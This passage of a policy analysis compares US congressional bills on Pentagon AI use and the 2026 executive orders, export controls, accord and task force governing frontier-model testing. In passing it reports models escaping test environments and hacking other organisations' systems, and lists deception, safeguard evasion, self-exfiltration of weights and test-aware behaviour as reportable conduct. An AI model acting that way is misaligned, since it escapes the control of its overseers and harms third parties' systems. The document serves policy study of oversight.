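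Gillibrand's bill would forbid this for citizens and permanent residents who are in the country. The Pentagon could not use AI to identify them across datasets, map their routines or associations, give them threat scores or build dossiers on them. The ban covers the analysis itself, so it would apply even if the agency had bought the data lawfully. The bill makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for specific and credible threats to Pentagon staff or facilities, and for people who consent. The last use on the bill's list of banned uses, selecting someone for investigation, has a further exception for activity "expressly authorized by Federal law". An agency might claim that this exception applies to the whole list, but it would still have to find a statute that authorised the project, whereas now it can go ahead if no statute forbids it.

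Schiff's bill is stricter on paper. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track or infer the location of "any individual in the United States", including people on temporary visas, without a court order or other legal requirement. It would also forbid using AI to infer anyone's religion and stop the Pentagon from buying Americans' personal data from brokers. However, a later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from all of these prohibitions. That wording comes from Directive 3000.09, where it makes sense because the directive is about weapons. In Schiff's bill, an agency could use it to argue that software for analysing phone records is exempt, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

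The committee's version would probably change little. Section 1647 forbids using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not permit, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover purchased data. But the section exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", and the agency already believes its project is lawful. The Arms Control Association also found this language less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

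### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 allows an autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it. Gillibrand's proposal would reverse that default by barring the Pentagon from developing or using such a weapon unless it fell within a short list of exceptions, mainly for defending bases and crewed platforms against incoming attacks. An operator would have to supervise the weapon, and it could target objects but not people. The exceptions would allow defences against the drone swarms and hypersonic missiles that Michael raised with Anthropic.

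For any other autonomous weapon, the defense secretary would have to explain to Congress why one with more human control could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The bill would speed up the vote by giving committees 20 days to act and limiting Senate debate to ten hours, but it has no exception for emergencies.

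Schiff's bill would write the directive's two rounds of senior review into law. For each engagement or class of engagements, a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". That guarantees that someone senior is accountable, but it could give control to an officer far from the fighting. The bill would also forbid a drone that has lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets. This limit is demanding because one of the main military reasons for making a drone autonomous is to keep it working when an enemy jams the radio link.

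The committee was more favourable to these weapons. Section 1647 would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. Weapons would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", wording that Kelly had sought in an amendment. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because the military can hold a commander responsible for a weapon the commander could not stop.

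The section does require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI and to keep a means of deactivating one that misbehaves. But the more detailed requirements, such as letting an operator end an attack at any stage, apply only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone designed to work without a radio link could argue that the drone does not have to let an operator end an attack.

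The Arms Control Association wrote that the committee would codify the directive's existing review. The committee's version would also weaken that review in one respect. Instead of three senior officials, the under secretary for research and engineering or anyone the defense secretary designated could approve a weapon at each stage, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would no longer have a formal say. Each approval would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" versions of the weapon.

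The House version asked for less. Basumallik and colleagues report that it gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. A House Armed Services Committee draft paired this requirement with a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models.

Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, as Claude reportedly did in Maven, is harder to regulate because it is not a weapon. Gillibrand would class it as a "high-consequence" application, which would need testing, usage logs and written approval from an official of at least under secretary rank. Schiff's bill covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets but exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify targets. The committee would require reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but it too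 exempts systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether Maven would need a review.

Lawmakers agree more about nuclear weapons. The committee would ban using AI for the decision to launch or detonate one, which goes further than the policy statement Congress passed for fiscal year 2025. Gillibrand would also forbid AI from selecting nuclear targets, a ban the committee left out. Schiff would revive the Biden framework's rule against removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision.

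### What suppliers would have to report

Gillibrand's bill would require a reporting clause in the contract of every company that provides the Pentagon with a frontier model, including contracts already in force. The company would report to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. It would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, an attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, or tampering with training data or safety filters. A model's attempt to copy out its own weights would count as theft.

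The company would have seven days to report a serious security flaw or any "materially concerning model behavior" that the Pentagon did not already know about. Examples in the bill include deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and automated research towards more powerful AI. The defense secretary would pass each report to the contracting officer and to the offices responsible for AI and cybersecurity, and notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days.

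The Senate committee adopted much of this in section 1634, but applied it to a narrower group of companies and required more frequent paperwork. The section would cover contractors that had at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and had either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. A contractor would have to describe its security practices and any concerning model behaviour when it bid, and certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. The 72-hour deadline would apply only to acute national security risks, which the secretary would also have to report to the armed services committees within seven days.

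These duties would help the Pentagon and Congress learn about faults that only a developer can see, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. But a supplier might hesitate to report such faults. The D.C. Circuit has upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because of restrictions the company openly built into Claude, and a report that a model evades its safeguards would be stronger evidence of risk. Both proposals protect trade secrets, but neither stops the Pentagon from using a supplier's report to justify a penalty. A company that expected punishment might also search less thoroughly for faults.

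The Pentagon would also not have to tell suppliers how it uses their models or whether a model had contributed to a mistaken strike, even though suppliers would tell the Pentagon how the models behave.

### How Congress would enforce the limits

The three proposals rely on different combinations of reports, approvals and certifications:

| Method | Gillibrand | Schiff | Senate committee (sections 1634 and 1647) |
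|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | 15 days before the first use of a high-consequence category, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Reports twice a year on uses, serious incidents and weapons that break the rules | Within seven days of a supplier's report of an acute risk |
| Disclosure by suppliers | Within 72 hours or seven days | None | With each bid, every 90 days, and within 72 hours for acute risks |
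| Certification | Defense secretary certifies each permitted weapon 30 days before fielding | Defense secretary attests within about a year whether each weapon in use complies | An official verifies each weapon before development and before fielding |
| Weapons that fall outside the rules | Need a joint resolution | Pentagon must stop using them | Need verification before fielding |

Schiff's bill has the harshest consequence but partly weakens it. The Pentagon must "immediately cease all use" of a weapon that it cannot certify, yet in the same report to Congress it may justify continuing to use that weapon while it fixes the problem. The bill also requires the Pentagon to update whistleblower protections for everyone who develops or uses military AI. That could help a supplier's engineer who saw a forbidden project, because the engineer could report a breach of the law and not just of the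 supplier's terms.

Neither Gillibrand nor Schiff would cut off funding for a forbidden use, specifically require an inspector general to look for one, or let the people affected sue. Both would rely largely on the Pentagon to report its own conduct. The committee would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office a central role in checking autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office might not have enough staff to do the work.

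### The case for a statute

A law would hold every supplier to the same rule. At present, a company that refuses a use can lose the work to a competitor that accepts it, which happened to Anthropic. If Congress banned the use, no company would lose work to a rival by refusing it. A law would also address Luckey's complaint about a patchwork of company policies and Michael's complaint about limits that Congress never passed.

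Statutes also last longer than policies. Biden's list of prohibited uses lasted about 20 months, but a president who wanted to repeal a statute would need a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Contracts are no more durable than policies, because the parties can amend them in private.

Courts can order the government to obey a statute, which they rarely do for a contract, but this enforcement advantage is limited because people seldom know that an agency has analysed their data. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. People challenging a secret AI project would face the same problem, so a ban also needs a reporting duty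 or an inspector with access to the logs.

Suppliers might benefit most from limits written into law. A supplier that refused a request it thought was illegal could cite the statute instead of its own values. The Pentagon would find it harder to call the refusal an attempt to set military policy, since Congress would have set that policy.

### The case against

A mistake in a statute is harder to correct than one in a Pentagon directive. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select *and* engage targets on their own, but Schiff's bill covers any that can "identify, select, or engage" them. An ordinary homing missile engages its target without further help, so the change from "and" to "or" could classify it as an autonomous weapon. Pentagon officials could fix such an error in a directive within weeks, but Congress might not correct it until the next annual defence bill.

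The technology also changes faster than Congress legislates. Developers release new models many times a year, and a rule based on what today's models get wrong could block a weapon that later proved safer for civilians than the alternative. In a war, a vote on each new weapon might take too long. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law while letting the Pentagon waive some of it, or make detailed rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed them. Both ideas reduce the risk of obsolete rules, but a waiver returns discretion to the officials the law was meant to limit, and an expiry date makes the law much less durable.

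Vague wording can make a limit hard to enforce. The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and the committee tried to define the phrase by creating two levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. But the definition does not specify how much human judgment either level requires, so a court asked to enforce it would probably defer to the Pentagon.

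A weak statute could leave the public with less protection than no statute. The Pentagon could argue that Congress had considered the issue and chosen to allow everything it did not forbid. A supplier that wanted a stricter term would then seem to be overruling Congress rather than filling a gap. The committee's language on surveillance carries this risk because it reads like a ban but appears to permit most of what agencies already do.

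The case for a statute is therefore stronger for surveillance and nuclear launch decisions than for the design of other weapons, because objections to the first two do not depend mainly on how good the models are. For other weapons, Congress could specify who must approve them, what records the military must keep and when it must report failures to lawmakers, and leave the technical tests to policy.

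### Where the companies stand

No leading developer, defence technology firm or major trade association appears to have publicly supported or opposed any of these bills by name. Lobbying disclosures would not reveal their positions either, because lobbyists must list the bills and issues they worked on but not which side their client took.

Companies have said things that bear on the question, though each statement leaves something important open:

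| Company or group | Stated view | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The law has not caught up with AI surveillance, and fully autonomous weapons need oversight that does not yet exist | Which statute would satisfy it |
| OpenAI | Existing law already heavily restricts domestic surveillance by the Pentagon | Whether Congress should ban the analysis of purchased data for all suppliers |
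| Google | There is a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Whether it wants that consensus to be legally binding |
| Microsoft | AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or independently start a war | Whether a person should approve individual strikes |
| Anduril | Elected government should set the limits | What the limits should be |
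| Palantir | The Pentagon needs wide freedom while rival countries build the same tools, but domestic agencies should have limits | Which rule applies when the Pentagon analyses data about Americans |
| Trade associations | Suppliers need clear terms and fair procedures | Whether Congress should restrict what agencies do with AI |

A company may have said nothing about a bill because it is content with it, prefers to lobby privately or through an association, or fears annoying its largest customer. Anthropic and Anduril both seem to have reasons to welcome legislation, but Anthropic might find the committee's surveillance language too weak, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, would have a commercial reason to oppose Gillibrand's ban.

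The industry's comments on the GSA clause are a better guide to how it might view the reporting duties. TechNet called a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents workable, so the deadlines in these bills might not be the main difficulty. Palantir objected to holding a platform provider responsible for another company's model, and section 1634 would make contractors obtain information from the developers whose models they use. BSA wanted its members to be able to use government inputs and outputs to improve their products, but section 1637 would bar suppliers from using Pentagon data for this without express permission. If companies lobby on the defence bill, they may focus on these provisions, which affect their costs more directly than the limits on surveillance and weapons do.

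## What government testing of models companies accept

The reporting duties in the Senate bills depend on developers describing their own models honestly. In pre-release testing, the government itself examines a new model before its wide release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to some version of this. The remaining disputes are over whether a developer may decline testing, whether the rules should be public, and whether a bad result should stop a release.

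Such testing is separate from the dispute over military use. Testers want to know what a model could do for any user, such as break into a power company's network. A developer can therefore welcome the tests and still refuse to allow the military "any lawful use" of its models. But the testing and the dispute involve some of the same officials, because the NSA, which has the largest role in the tests, is part of the Pentagon and also uses the models.

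Trump began his term by freeing AI developers from federal constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed his change of course to new models that find security flaws very quickly, including Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over safety concerns. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute, announced agreements in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

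### The June order, step by step

On 2 June, three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary review process with developers.

The developer can first ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", since the review applies only to those. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The designation also depends only on what a model can do, so a covered model may have excellent safeguards or none.

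If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", so from 1 September at the earliest. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The order sets no waiting period before the public launch.

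"Access" could mean that testers send the model questions over a secure connection or receive a copy of its weights, and that they test it with or without its safeguards. The order calls for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and the government's "use" of the model. Terms on use matter because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so.

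The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) share responsibility for the process. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. A developer with a CAISI agreement could therefore face two sets of tests by different parts of the government, plus the testing of national security systems under NSPM-11.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so under its terms a developer could release a model that alarmed the testers. It also gives a developer no way to contest a designation, because a closing clause rules out any right enforceable in court. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but noted that it builds "significant institutional architecture",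 which a later president could make compulsory.

Industry had bargained over the length of the review. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump declined to sign that draft on 21 May and said he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

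### Export controls and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, before officials had set up the voluntary process, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls let the department require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States. A developer that serves customers over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models in response.

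PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, said that the administration lifted some of the controls on 26 June but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Both models returned on 1 July.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Under the June order, participation was supposed to be voluntary, with the developer and the government selecting early partners together.

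Worry about cyberattacks explains the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI better than a grudge over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon does, because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and still had to restrict its model. But that worry doesn't explain why one company received a binding order and the other a request.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had created an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Any moratorium was brief, and both companies have released stronger models since. Khan was more persuasive when he said that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they would need to judge a model quickly.

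### What the companies asked for

The leading companies' first public reactions to the order were warm. *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026) quotes Altman saying that the order "gets the balance right" and Microsoft's Brad Smith calling it "an important step". Clark also writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others feared "approval creep", in which a voluntary review gradually becomes a requirement to get permission, but quotes nobody from those companies saying so. The events of June made that fear reasonable for any developer.

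Companies may also have been reluctant to complain, so their praise is weak evidence of what they think. A policy adviser who works with major laboratories told Politico that the laboratories seemed to be "walking on eggshells", and industry representatives said that pressing the White House for answers might bring export controls on companies.

Paul Lekas of SIIA, a trade group whose members include Anthropic and Google, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and that releases should not depend on "a one-off license process".

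OpenAI published the most developed proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, on the day Trump signed the order. It argued that choices about frontier AI should go through democratic processes, and that the federal government has things no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack. This is a good argument for government testers, because a developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws but may not know which of those flaws a hostile state is already exploiting.

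The blueprint would also write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. One of them, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. Federal rules modelled on it would bind developers without requiring them to get a licence. They would also add relatively little to OpenAI's obligations, since it already has to comply in California.

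Two of Anthropic's leaders have discussed a much stronger power, writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They said this would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. A voluntary American review could not achieve that. Google has said less publicly about how the government should test models, though it accepted CAISI's evaluations in May.

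Smaller companies have different worries. The National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order* called for a framework that protects intellectual property and works "for companies of all sizes", and for Congress to replace differing state laws with one federal standard. A 30-day review costs a large developer some revenue, but it might leave a one-product start-up with nothing to sell.

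| Request | Who has made it publicly | What the June order provides |
|---|---|---|
| One main testing body | SIIA, which in 2024 backed the AI Safety Institute for the role | Three departments share responsibility |
| A short review | Some industry officials, who wanted 14 days | Up to 30 days |
| Known rules | SIIA, which asked for a formal process | A classified benchmark and a framework for officials to design later |
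| Protection of trade secrets | National Artificial Intelligence Association | Terms on confidentiality and intellectual property |
| A right of appeal | No leading developer or major association, as far as the public record shows | None |
| Binding rules for all developers | OpenAI and the National Artificial Intelligence Association, through federal law | Voluntary participation |

Surprisingly, companies have not asked for a way to appeal, though a developer would need one most when the government acts as it did in June. Federal law exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. A developer could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but such a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks.

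Some people outside the industry think the order is too lenient with developers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but said the government must be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The export controls showed that officials could already do this in some cases, but Aguirre's proposal would give them that power openly.

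### The confidential talks in August

On 4 August, three days after the deadline for the voluntary process, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules would stay confidential and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy and that technology companies proposed ways to keep receiving federal contracts. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

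Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could train a model to score below the threshold without making it less dangerous. But officials could publish who decides, how long a review lasts and what may follow a bad result without revealing the test questions.

Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the talks. A laboratory that did not attend may not know whether its next model is likely to count as covered, and so may not know when it can promise the model to customers. The large developers can press for terms that suit them without outsiders knowing what they asked for. If they made concessions on testing to protect their government contracts, as Tucker's account suggests they might have, the framework is less voluntary than it appears.

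### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, which told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, distinguished the name change from the accord that technology companies signed the same day.

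According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord alongside Trump. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

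The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The first is internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The second layer is a separate internal team that checks that the monitoring works, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses it. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

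Banks manage their risks in a similar way, but government examiners also inspect banks and can penalise them. Under the accord, each company arranges its own outside audit instead of facing government examiners. The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore its measures, and no regulator can punish them unless the measures become law. The signatories wrote that such a law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

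The companies had recently struggled to control their own models. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed related incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a New York Times report from the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong board committee might have acted on such warnings, but only if it had received them.

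Basu also found that the signing had not settled how much regulation should follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

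In November GAO found that safeguards on four leading public chatbots had failed to prevent dangerous misuse (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This weakens the case for self-policing, since three of the four came from companies whose leaders had made safety central to their public image. It also supports wider government testing, because the benchmark in the June order measures hacking ability, not whether safeguards work.

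The European Union relies less on developers' voluntary cooperation. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct safety testing and report incidents, as CGTN noted. These requirements also apply to American developers that offer their models in the EU.

### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head it. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical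 infrastructure, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the task force's 120 days began in mid-October, they will end in mid-February 2027.

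It is unclear what the task force could do to a laboratory that stayed silent. A presidential task force cannot create a legal duty to report by itself, although several bills in Congress would. Its members do have their own powers. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often sued companies that broke their published privacy promises. It might do the same to a developer that advertised the accord's audits and then skipped them. That would give the accord some legal force, but there is no public sign that the FTC plans to do it.

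### Whether this is licensing without law

In October a Lawfare analysis called the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system because of how its measures work together. The June order disclaims any licence requirement, but the disclaimer covers only the section on testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without contradicting the order. A developer considering skipping the voluntary review now knows that the government may block its model anyway.

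A licensing law normally specifies which products need approval, what the applicant must show, how long the regulator has to decide, and where a refused applicant can appeal. The public record contains almost none of this for AI models. Even the supply-chain statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic require a written finding that no milder measure would be enough. The administration did not publicly explain why it kept Fable 5 blocked after relaxing the other controls, so neither competitors nor Congress could judge whether the risk justified the decision.

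There is a serious case for flexibility. Models' hacking ability rose so quickly in 2026 that a threshold written into law in January might have been useless by June. Officials sometimes learn of a danger from intelligence they cannot publish, and they may need to act within days. The voluntary process also lets them change the benchmark, the review period and the choice of partners without waiting for Congress. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic quickly, but might have taken longer if it had needed a formal rulemaking.

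These arguments justify letting officials change the tests and act in emergencies, but not denying a developer a deadline for a decision, written reasons or an appeal. Officials could protect intelligence sources by giving a classified explanation to the developer's cleared staff, and a short emergency block could expire unless they justified extending it.

The charge of licensing is also too broad, because no public evidence shows that every new frontier model needs permission. The two clear cases both date from June. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell whether they were improvised responses to unusually capable models or the start of a routine. The administration could settle this by publishing the procedure, which would not require a new law.
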